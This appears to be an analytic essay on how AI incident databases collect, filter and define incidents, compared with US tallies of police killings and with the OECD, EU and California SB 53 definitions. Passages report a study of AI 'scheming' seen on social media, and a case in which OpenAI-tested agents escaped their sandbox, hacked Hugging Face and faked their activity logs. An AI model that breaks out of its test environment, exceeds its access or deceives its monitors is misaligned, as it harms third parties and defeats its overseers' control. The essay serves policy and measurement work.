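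BJS estimated from the pilot that about 1,900 arrest-related deaths of all kinds occurred in a year. The old program had recorded an average of about 690 a year from 2003 to 2009. Some of the difference could reflect a real increase, but the new method clearly found deaths that the old one would have missed. The new method was also expensive, and BJS warned anyone considering it on a large scale to weigh the cost. The Justice Department gave the job to another office and never put the full method into regular use.

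### Why deaths are easier to count than most harms

Several features of police killings help outsiders count them. Each killing involves one person, usually identified by name, and one date, which is why Feldman and colleagues could find 91% of their cases in a national index. Officials create a death record whether or not the family complains, and though it may hide the police's role, it confirms that the person died. Police shootings also interest local reporters, who can often get at least a basic account from the department.

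The BJS results show how quickly coverage falls when one of these features is missing. Of the 424 deaths in the pilot, all in encounters with police, the news search found nearly every killing but only about half of the accidental deaths. Feldman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no official or news-based system kept a national count of people whom police injured but did not kill. Most AI harms, which often leave no official record, are more like those injuries than like fatal shootings.

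### What the independent lists depended on

All four lists relied on local journalists to report deaths. Judging by the BJS search, nearly one case in five could be missed if a single article about it went unpublished. News reports also give less detail than researchers might want, and that detail often comes from the police. Fatal Encounters lacked the person's race in 39% of its records. Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) reports that public reporting had named an officer in only 393 of 1,314 killings.

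The lists also drew on one another. The *Guardian* began with Fatal Encounters and Killed by Police, the *Post* monitored both, and Fatal Encounters checked its records against the two newspapers. This made each list more complete, but we can learn little from their agreement about deaths that never reached the news.

Comparing the tallies still helped catch errors. When the *Post*'s figures seemed to show a fall in fatal shootings in 2021, a criminologist compared them with other databases in *Another post about OIS data* and concluded that there had been no fall. The *Post* had apparently become slower at adding cases.

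These projects had few people and little money. Burghart ran Fatal Encounters from his dining room table and did most of the weekly updates himself. In *Life and Death in Draft Form*, an appeal to supporters, he wrote that donations were coming in at about half the rate he needed. According to Media Impact Funders, the *Guardian* paid for The Counted entirely from its editorial budget. That project covered only two years. Fatal Encounters ended in 2021, and the *Post* stopped collecting cases at the end of 2024.

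Mapping Police Violence has continued, but it does not cover everything the closed tallies did. Fatal Encounters recorded 358 deaths in vehicle pursuits and 238 suicides in 2017. Mapping Police Violence excludes suicides and any chase death that police did not directly cause, although Campaign Zero has begun tracking fatal chases internally. When Mapping Police Violence revised its coding in July 2026, it had too few analysts to update every record at once, so it applied two of the changed fields to the newest records first.

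Campaign Zero reports that killings by police fell from 1,383 in 2024 to 1,314 in 2025, the first decrease in six years. This fall of 69 is smaller than the gap between two counts for 2024. A separate website that also uses the name Mapping Police Violence had at least 1,260 killings for that year, according to *Trump shuts down police misconduct database as killings soar* (The Black Wall Street Times, 2025). Some of that gap may be due to cases that Campaign Zero added later, and its 2025 total may also rise as more deaths come to light. In 2021 a researcher could check a suspicious fall against the other long-running lists, but neither the *Post* nor Fatal Encounters has data for 2025.

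## How AI incident databases collect and filter reports

The three large AI incident databases depend on the press, much as the tallies of police killings depended on local journalists. People choose and edit the entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, while software does nearly all of this work for the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

AIM is far larger as a result. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in the spring of 2026, AIID had 1,460 incidents and AIM had 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards). By late November, AIM listed about 18,935 entries and AIID's incident numbers had reached 1783, which is slightly above its actual count because editors retire the numbers of duplicate records. AIID has been adding 40 to 50 incidents a month, and AIM adds about that many entries every two or three days.

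### AIID's contributors and editors

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began with Google searches. According to AIID, a research assistant drew search terms from links that two researchers had collected, then read the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now submit a report through a web form, and AIID asks people to submit an event even if they doubt it qualifies. Most submissions are news articles, but some are academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

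People had sent AIID 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026. Of these, 934 were anonymous, and the other 4,932 came from 123 people who gave their names. The named contributors sent an average of 40 each, but few sent close to that number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined a March 2025 copy of the database and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted one. If that pattern still holds, more than half of the named contributors together supplied 1% or 2% of the named submissions. The most prolific submitters were current or former AIID editors.

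AIID therefore depends heavily on what a few people read. Most contributors submit an incident when they happen to come across an article about it, according to correspondence between AIID and its contributors described by Mengesha and colleagues. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. If one of the busiest contributors took up a new subject or stopped submitting, the database's totals could change noticeably even if the number of harms stayed the same.

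*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for an editor to ask when screening a submission: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system was identifiable, whether that system helped cause the event, whether anyone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether at least one source supports the account. The editor then searches for an existing record of the incident. If there is one, the editor files the new article under the same incident number, along with reports of any later lawsuit, recall or apology. In the copy of the database that Richards and colleagues studied, 962 incidents had 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 per incident.

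For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the alleged developer, the organisation or person using the system, and those harmed. AIID publishes all this with the source reports, and researchers can download the whole database. Editors don't investigate whether an allegation is true, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

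Databases can add incidents long after they happen. In mid-2026, AIID added a June 2021 incident in which Maryland police allegedly arrested Kimberlee Williams by mistake after a facial-recognition lead. AIID's incident count for a given year can therefore change years later.

Sean McGregor, who founded AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident records, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened in the way he hoped. AIID began labelling official responses from companies in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found them for only 48 of the 962 incidents. None of the responses appeared to have come directly from the company involved.

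### What AIID's editors find hard to settle

Even with a full set of articles, editors may not know when an incident happened or how many incidents to record. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes the recurring problems.

Atherton and McGregor's example of an uncertain date is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody outside the government can say exactly when the faulty component came into use, and the end of the harm is equally hard to date because some of the children went into foster care. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event if they can find it, then the date of the first harm, then the date of a lawsuit or first report, and, as a last resort,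 the publication date of the main article. Some dates in AIID are therefore those of a lawsuit, report or article, which can come years after the harm.

The same system can also fail many times in similar ways. One AIID incident number covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reports did not give enough detail to separate the crashes. Fabricated videos and images in Kosovo have at least 15 incident numbers. Both decisions are defensible, but counting AIID entries gives the Kosovo fabrications at least 15 times as much weight as those Tesla crashes.

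Articles often omit other facts, such as which model was involved or how many people it affected. In a profile on the AI Incident Database's website, one editor said that finding the first date of harm and the system's developer could take a long time, and that some articles covered several harms at once. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company may not have this information if it kept poor logs or someone destroyed them. Requiring companies to report would reduce these gaps but not eliminate them.

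### AIAAIC

AIAAIC works much like AIID. Richards and colleagues describe both as collections of public reports, mainly from the news and trade press, to which anyone can submit an incident for editors to review. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists AIAAIC among five incident databases. It describes such databases as relying mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers to enter the data, and irregular donations. AIM is also among the five, but it uses software instead of volunteers to enter the data.

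In one AIAAIC entry, a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues, who used this case in their study of harms to children, took only the year of occurrence from most AIAAIC records but got a full date from AIM records. A researcher tracking monthly changes would need to go back to AIAAIC's original sources.

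### How AIM's software sorts the news

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same incident into an "event". AIM receives only the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning or facial recognition. A story about tenants rejected by "screening software" might never get such a tag.

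The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models filter and label news events. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify the articles about each event in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If the models first label an event an incident but then classify two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. The final label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote about the event.

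A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets, with preference for outlets that rank highly in their own country. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it finds no match, AIM creates a new entry. The OECD describes no step at which a person checks the result, and it states that it does not independently verify the information.

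About 1,000 AI-related events a day go through this process. The OECD's page puts the number classified as incidents or hazards at about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. AIM's growth between the spring and November of 2026 averaged roughly 20 entries a day. Some of that growth may have come from older material, because the OECD has been using the current method to reprocess entries from before November 2024, which an earlier system had sorted.

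The software adds articles to an event for only four days, which covers the peak of most news stories. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to become separate events. If a newspaper reports a chatbot user's death in March, the family sues in June, and the company settles in December, one death ends up with three entries and three dates unless the similarity check links them.

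The two databases treat later news about an incident differently. The OECD's AIM has an entry dated 29 September 2026 for an appeals court's decision to uphold a copyright ruling against the company Ross Intelligence. AIID's editors would normally file such a decision under the original dispute. Duplicate entries are one reason the eight AIM matches for 2024 in Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot study were reduced to a single case.

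AIM publishes a reason for each label, which makes some of its mistakes easy to spot. The OECD's entry *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025), for instance, has a machine-written explanation that identifies the cat's death as the harm and the car's AI as its direct cause. Checking many entries is harder because AIM offers no bulk download and its website exports at most 100 results at a time. Mengesha and colleagues had to download batches for different dates and combine them.

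### Entries that do not describe an incident

Some AIM entries describe AI preventing harm. In one OECD entry from April 2026, an automated alert from Meta told police in Uttar Pradesh, India, about an 18-year-old's suicide-related Instagram post, and officers reached the teenager within 12 minutes. The entry is labeled "AI incident" even though its summary praises the technology for preventing harm. The software apparently could have labeled it a beneficial use, because the published explanation for a different entry, about an AI pilot for combat jets, mentions a separate category for such uses.

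Composite stories are a more common problem. These articles cover a trend or a type of harm, often with several cases, and AIM's filters frequently let them through as if each article described a single event.

AIID also includes entries that do not describe individual people, despite its human editors. Of the 12 entries for 2025 that matched Mengesha and colleagues' question about chatbots and self-harm, only six did. Three reported safety tests in which researchers got harmful answers from chatbots. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide advises editors to leave out test results with no real-world consequence and claims they cannot trace to identifiable events.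 Under those rules, several of the other six entries might not have become incidents, though the guide allows exceptions.

An incident may also turn out not to involve AI. Many titles AIID added in mid-2026 describe a video or image as "purportedly" AI-generated because the sources did not prove it. If later reporting undermines the claim, editors are supposed to revise the entry or remove it from the incident collection, but someone has to notice the correction first. AIM writes its summary when it first adds an entry, so a correction that appears two weeks later would probably not change the summary and might produce a second entry.

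### Which harms get in

Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims are the most likely to reach an incident database. AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and they fit this pattern. Atherton sorted them by theme and put 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence operations. Only five fell under employment, pricing and profiling, and eight under civil rights, public-sector power and automated institutional decisions. Some of this imbalance reflects what the editors were researching. But a program that scores job applicants or sets rents can affect thousands of people and still produce only one entry or none.

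AIID's rules make slow harms harder to include even after a journalist has reported them. Suppose a study finds that a lender's software rejects more applicants from certain districts, but doesn't identify any particular decision. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to file such evidence as an "issue", AIID's term for a risk or concern not yet tied to a specific event, until they can identify the underlying incidents. This may be a change of practice. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID recorded harms to society as incidents, such as YouTube's recommendations reportedly steering election-fraud videos towards people who already doubted the result. McGregor says AIID still constantly refines its inclusion criteria, which is another reason to be careful when comparing counts from different years.

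Databases also exclude poorly documented cases. An AIID editor needs a source that clearly supports the date, the system, how the harm happened and who suffered it. Jiao and colleagues likewise accepted an incident only if the report had enough detail to classify it. Even so, they could not classify the harm to the individual child from the reports for 112 of their 1,331 incidents.

Their results also reflect gaps in public reporting. Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use had 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is the greater problem. Parents, police and reporters can all recognise the harm when a fake nude image spreads through a school, but a child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never do anything that would make the news.

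### When one database dominates a merged set

Researchers often combine databases to try to fill the gaps in each. In Jiao and colleagues' dataset of 1,331 incidents, 1,143 (86%) came from AIM and the remaining 188 came from the other two databases. The totals therefore depend largely on how AIM collects and filters reports.

Suppose that half of the AIM incidents involved deepfakes, compared with a fifth of those from the other two databases. The merged set would have about 609 deepfake incidents out of 1,331, or 46%. That is close to AIM's own 50%, though a reader might take it as the combined evidence of three sources. Errors carry over in the same way. If one in eight of the AIM entries were a leftover duplicate or a composite story, there would be about 143 bad entries, slightly more than AIAAIC's whole contribution of 141. Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates and classified every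 incident by hand, so their error rate may be much lower. Anyone who reuses such a set should still check whether a finding holds in each database separately.

### Automated severity labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label incidents from AIID instead of collecting its own. The company Arcola AI built and runs the labeling system. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes ratings for 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a large number of "negligible" ratings for financial loss does not mean that many people lost small sums. One incident can also count under several kinds of harm.

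MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. MIT says the labels agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This makes the labels useful for sorting a large collection, but it cannot fill gaps in the collection, because a model can rate only what the articles report. MIT also notes that its scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates incidents one at a time.

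The labels make it easier to see what AIID contains. According to MIT, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of the reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. Deepfakes have spread in that time, but they also leave a video or recording that a reporter can show to readers, which few other AI harms do.

### Collecting incidents from social media

Databases can depend less on news by collecting accounts directly from users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried this in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for cases in which an AI system appeared to be "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) and for related behaviour, such as openly disobeying instructions. Newspapers rarely report such cases, but users often post screenshots of them.

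The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts but was instructed to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their images and scored the evidence out of 9. Posts that scored at least 5 counted as credible reports.

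| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

To identify separate incidents in the reports, the researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that involved the same AI product and the same action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. They checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that this process could have missed some duplicates and merged some separate incidents.

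Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5. That score requires a transcript or screenshot for which an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence can be partial or its credibility open to some doubt. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

Faked screenshots are a concern. Links to shared conversations are safer because users can't alter them. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions, unclear context and behaviour that could be an ordinary error. They looked into the background of some cases but did not routinely contact the people who posted them, and they accept that some reports may be false.

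To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with the experts' consensus. That is a good result, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas real cases were very rare among the posts the model had to judge. If the model had wrongly accepted 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 credible reports would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is too small to rule that out. The test also did not measure how many genuine cases were among the 3.2 million posts that the first model discarded.

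This method has its own bias in who reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many of its users work with AI or are interested in AI safety. A programmer whose coding assistant deletes files against instructions may well post a screenshot there, whereas a patient probably has no screenshot of a false entry in her medical record.

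## What counts as an incident, and who decides the cause

Somebody has to decide whether each report of harm, whatever its source, describes the kind of event the database counts. People often use four terms for deaths involving police interchangeably. An arrest-related death is any death in the process of arrest, whatever the cause. A law enforcement homicide is a killing by an officer, lawful or not. A justifiable homicide is a killing that the police class as lawful. A fatal shooting is a death from an officer's gunfire, which a reporter can usually establish without deciding whether the officer was right to fire.

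The differences matter most when nobody fired a gun. Mary Croker, 41, died in July 2010 shortly after Baltimore County police officers restrained her, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review in 2010 Death of Mary Croker* (2026). The state medical examiner's office ruled the manner of her death "undetermined". The table below applies each list's rules to a death like hers, assuming the officers were arresting her. It ignores the years each list ran and does not show whether any list recorded her death.

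| List or category | If ruled undetermined | If ruled a homicide |
|---|---|---|
| ARD program, all deaths | Included | Included |
| ARD program, homicides only | Left out | Included |
| FBI's SHR, justifiable homicides | Probably left out | Included if police report it as justifiable |
| Death certificates, "legal intervention" | Left out | Included if the certificate mentions police |
| Fatal Encounters | Included | Included |
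| The Counted | Depends on the reporters' view of the cause | Included |
| Mapping Police Violence | Depends on the researchers' view of the cause | Included |
| *Washington Post* | Left out | Left out |

Only the ARD program's full count and Fatal Encounters would include such a death without anyone ruling on its cause.

### How a medical examiner's ruling changes a count

American death certificates have included an entry for "manner of death" since 1910. In Maryland the options are natural, accident, suicide, homicide and undetermined. Medical examiners in other countries rarely make this ruling, which they regard as a matter for the courts.

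Medical examiners call a death a homicide when it results from another person's deliberate act, done to cause fear, harm or death. The person need not have meant to kill, and the term does not imply a crime. Under their professional guide, examiners should also apply a "but-for" test. Suppose a man with heart disease dies while officers are pressing on his back. If he would have survived that day but for the pressure, his death was not natural, however ill he was.

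Maryland audited how consistently its examiners applied these rules (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2025). David Fowler, the state's chief medical examiner from 2003 to 2019, had testified at the trial of the officer who killed George Floyd that the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined. More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of the deaths in custody that Fowler's office had handled, which led to the audit.

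Its designers searched 1,313 case files and chose 87 unexpected deaths that had occurred during or soon after restraint. They removed the names, the dead person's race and the original ruling from each file. Twelve outside forensic pathologists took part, and three of them judged each death independently. The three then learned the person's race and could change their minds, though they rarely did. If they disagreed, they met to look for a consensus. They did not see the original ruling by the medical examiner's office until afterwards.

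The office had ruled 12 of the 87 deaths homicides, while all three reviewers agreed on homicide for 48. The office had classed the other 36 as undetermined (29), accidental (5) or natural (2). In five more cases, two of the three reviewers favoured homicide, according to *Attorney General Brown Announces Findings of Independent Audit* (2025). The homicide count is therefore 12, 48 or 53, depending on who decides and whether a majority of reviewers is enough.

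The missing homicides followed a pattern, because the medical examiner's office was less likely to rule a death a homicide when police had restrained the person or when the person was Black. In 42 cases it cited "excited" or "agitated" delirium, a supposed state of extreme agitation that medical organisations now reject as a cause of death. It ruled one of those deaths a homicide, while the reviewers thought 25 were.

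The audit's designers deliberately picked cases in which restraint might have mattered, so its results don't show that Maryland undercounted all homicides in custody by three-quarters. The reviewers could also usually tell from the files whether police were involved, so their views of the police may have influenced them. Some of the key research on the dangers of face-down restraint was published after these deaths, and according to the professional guide, disputes over manner of death often have no right answer. Still, reviewers who had not seen the original rulings were unanimous on 36 changes, which is hard to explain by borderline judgements alone.

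The medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 disputed rulings by July 2026, according to *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). The attorney general is reviewing the 41 cases for possible crimes and has found too little evidence to reopen Croker's case or that of James Adell, who died in 2013 and whose death had split the reviewers two to one. A death can be classified as a homicide on a death certificate without being a crime, so these decisions don't contradict the audit.

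### Four definitions of an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of a medical examiner. Editors judge the cause for AIID, and language models do so for AIM. Under California's law, a developer first has to judge whether an event involving its own model qualifies. AIID, AIM and the California law also define an incident differently.

The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes "adaptive criteria" based on a growing set of editorial rules, rather than a fixed definition. In practice, editors rely on five screening questions, which allow for near harm as well as actual harm. The page takes its inspiration from aviation, but aviation uses the terms differently. There, a cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns them.

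The OECD reserves "incident" for harm that has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or other damage to people's health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
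- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of a hazard differs only in that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harms. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Training a model on copyrighted material can be an incident even before anyone has used the model.

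The EU AI Act has a higher threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD also has a "serious AI incident" category, which Perset and Aranda aligned with a draft of the Act.

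California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower still. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of the following is a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
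- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators excluded models below that threshold to answer opponents'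 concerns.

These definitions differ in four respects:

| Definition | Actual or possible harm | Severity threshold | Causal link | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Actual or near harm | None | AI helped cause the event | A specific event |
| OECD incident | Actual | None | Direct or indirect | An event, a circumstance or a series of events |
| OECD hazard | Possible | None | Could plausibly lead to an incident | The same as for an incident |
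| EU serious incident | Actual | Serious harm, or any breach of rights obligations | Direct or indirect | An incident or malfunction |
| California critical safety incident | Actual, except for deception | Death, injury or catastrophe; for deception, increased catastrophic risk | AI causes the harm or, for a catastrophe, materially contributes | An incident; catastrophic harm must come from a single one |

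The causal link is often the hardest of the four to judge, because AI seldom causes harm without some human decision. When police arrest the wrong person after a false facial-recognition match, officers have also chosen to trust the match. Under a but-for test, the case counts if they would never have suspected that person without the match. If the AI had to be the main cause, a police department could blame careless officers and the case would go uncounted, much as restraint deaths did in Maryland. However, the but-for test can include too much. It would count a burglary if the burglar would never have found the house without a navigation app, and few people would call that an AI incident.

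### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI systems it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

The breach easily meets AIID's criteria. It is also an incident under the OECD's definition if breaking into a company's systems counts as harm to its property, as it seems to. Someone who required proof of loss might call it a hazard instead. Soon after the disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it was still unclear whether customers' or partners' data had been taken.

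California officials decided that the hack did not qualify under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The hack is not known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

The clause on deception is less clear. It requires no injury and exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED, however, summarised the law as covering only events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring.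 Officials could still conclude that this did not show "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the law leaves open to interpretation. The emergency services office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

OpenAI also told the European Union's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. OpenAI's disclosure does not establish that the breach was a "serious incident", since a company may inform a regulator as a precaution. With no known deaths or lasting damage to critical infrastructure, the argument for calling it one would most naturally rest on serious harm to property or a violation of obligations to protect rights.

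An event below California's reporting threshold can still be serious enough for the state to sue. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack of Hugging Face by the company's AI agents (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

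### One event or many

Even people who agree that the breach was an incident could count it differently. It was one attack on one company, but it involved at least two models and about 700 AI agents, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. A count of lawsuits would include California's suit. Any of these counts could be useful, but adding them together would be meaningless.

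Deciding what counts as one incident is seldom a problem with police killings, but an AI system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If a lender's software wrongly rejects 400 applicants and 30 of them join a single lawsuit, the case could be counted as one faulty system, one lawsuit or 400 victims. If ten of those applicants applied twice and were wrongly rejected both times, it could also be counted as 410 wrong decisions. The same problem arises with chatbot harms, because estimates often count conversations and one distressed user may have dozens.

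What counts as one incident can also determine whether harm crosses a severity threshold. Suppose unsupervised AI agents steal $2 million from each of 1,000 businesses, or $2 billion in all. The loss would be twice California's $1 billion threshold if the state treated the thefts as one incident, but nowhere near it if each theft were counted separately. Perset and Aranda allow a series of smaller incidents to amount to a serious one, but they don't explain how to decide which incidents belong together.

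A database can avoid some of the confusion by giving each event one entry and recording the numbers of people, decisions and lawsuits in separate fields. The number of people affected will often be unknown, but an empty field is still better than letting readers assume that one entry means one victim.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Supporters of broad definitions can point to the first year of California's SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local lists other events that SB 53 did not cover, including unauthorised access to outside systems by models at Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI agents' takeover of a German website in May. If California reported zero incidents for 2026, that total could be correct under the law's definition, but the public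 would learn nothing from it about these events. OpenAI now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A narrow definition has advantages, though. The legislature intended SB 53 to give early warning of grave risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies, not to count all AI harms. An emergency office that received thousands of minor reports might overlook an important one.

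Narrow categories also make comparisons easier. Everyone in the *Washington Post*'s database died after an on-duty officer shot them, so readers know what a rise or fall in the total refers to. A change in AIM's total is harder to interpret because its broader collection includes events as different as a cat killed by a driverless car and a teenager whom police reached in time because of an automated alert.

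But a precise category can still miss a change in how people are harmed. If police had shot fewer people and killed more through restraint, the *Post*'s figures would have shown an improvement even if total deaths had stayed the same. AI changes faster than policing, so a list of harms written one year is likely to omit some that matter the next.

Legislators can revise a definition that proves too narrow, and the governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law requires a yearly review only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not of "critical safety incident". In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom separately ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

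The case for collecting broadly is stronger for a public database than for a legal duty to report. Researchers can pick out the serious, well-documented cases from a broad collection, but they cannot recover cases that an editor rejected.

### Recording broadly and publishing several counts

The practical compromise is to record a wide range of events, label each by severity and strength of evidence, and publish totals under several definitions. BJS's 2015 pilot did something similar, giving a total for all arrest-related deaths and a separate figure for homicides. Maryland's 87 restraint deaths could be published the same way, with the original ruling and the reviewers' verdict side by side.

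Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 "scheming" incidents by requiring an evidence score of at least 5. A minimum of 6 would have left 182, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. Publishing all three totals would let readers see how much of the headline number rests on the weaker evidence.

An entry for the Hugging Face breach might record harm to one company and cite the developer's admission as evidence. It could note separately that the breach fits the OECD's definition of an incident, that California placed it below its threshold, and that two legal scholars consider it reportable in the EU. The entry should name whoever made each judgement and, if a judgement changes, keep the earlier one. Court findings would be stronger evidence than news reports for some entries, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM.

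This approach takes more work, because somebody has to assign the labels and revise them as evidence emerges. People will also dispute the labels. In Maryland, experienced pathologists with detailed case files still split two to one in at least five cases, and an AIID editor may have only a couple of news articles. With several totals available, a company could quote the smallest and a campaigner the largest. A database can limit this by choosing its main definition before it counts, and by publishing the entries so that others can check the result.

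Even a carefully labelled entry depends on what the people involved disclose. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its tests. If OpenAI had kept quiet, editors could still have recorded an attack by AI agents, but they might have had to leave the developer's name blank.

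## Why institutions under-report, and what makes them report more

The company or police department behind a harm often knows more about it than anyone else, and has the most to lose by disclosing it. Its choice comes down to a rough inequality. Reporting pays when

chance of discovery × cost of exposed concealment + benefit of reporting > cost of disclosure.

Suppose an insurer learns that its claims software has wrongly refused several hundred claims. Disclosure would cost it $10 million in compensation, legal fees and lost customers. If it kept quiet and a journalist exposed the errors, the bill would be $30 million, because fines and public anger over the concealment would come on top. Reporting promptly would also earn the insurer some goodwill from its regulator, worth $1 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

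If the chance of discovery is 10%, the left side is 0.1 × 30 + 1 = $4 million. That is below $10 million, so the insurer keeps quiet. Now suppose that reporters and the maintainers of a public database start looking for faulty insurance decisions, and the chance of discovery rises to 40%. The left side becomes $13 million, and the insurer does better to report, as it does whenever the chance of discovery is above 30%.

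This works only if being caught hiding an incident costs more than reporting it. If exposure would cost the insurer $10 million whether or not it had hidden the incident, a 40% chance of discovery would bring the left side to $5 million, and the insurer would stay silent until the chance reached 90%. The US Justice Department's collection of deaths in custody was an extreme case. Independent lists made missing deaths easy to find, but as of September 2022 the department had never imposed its grant penalty, so the high chance of discovery created no expected penalty.

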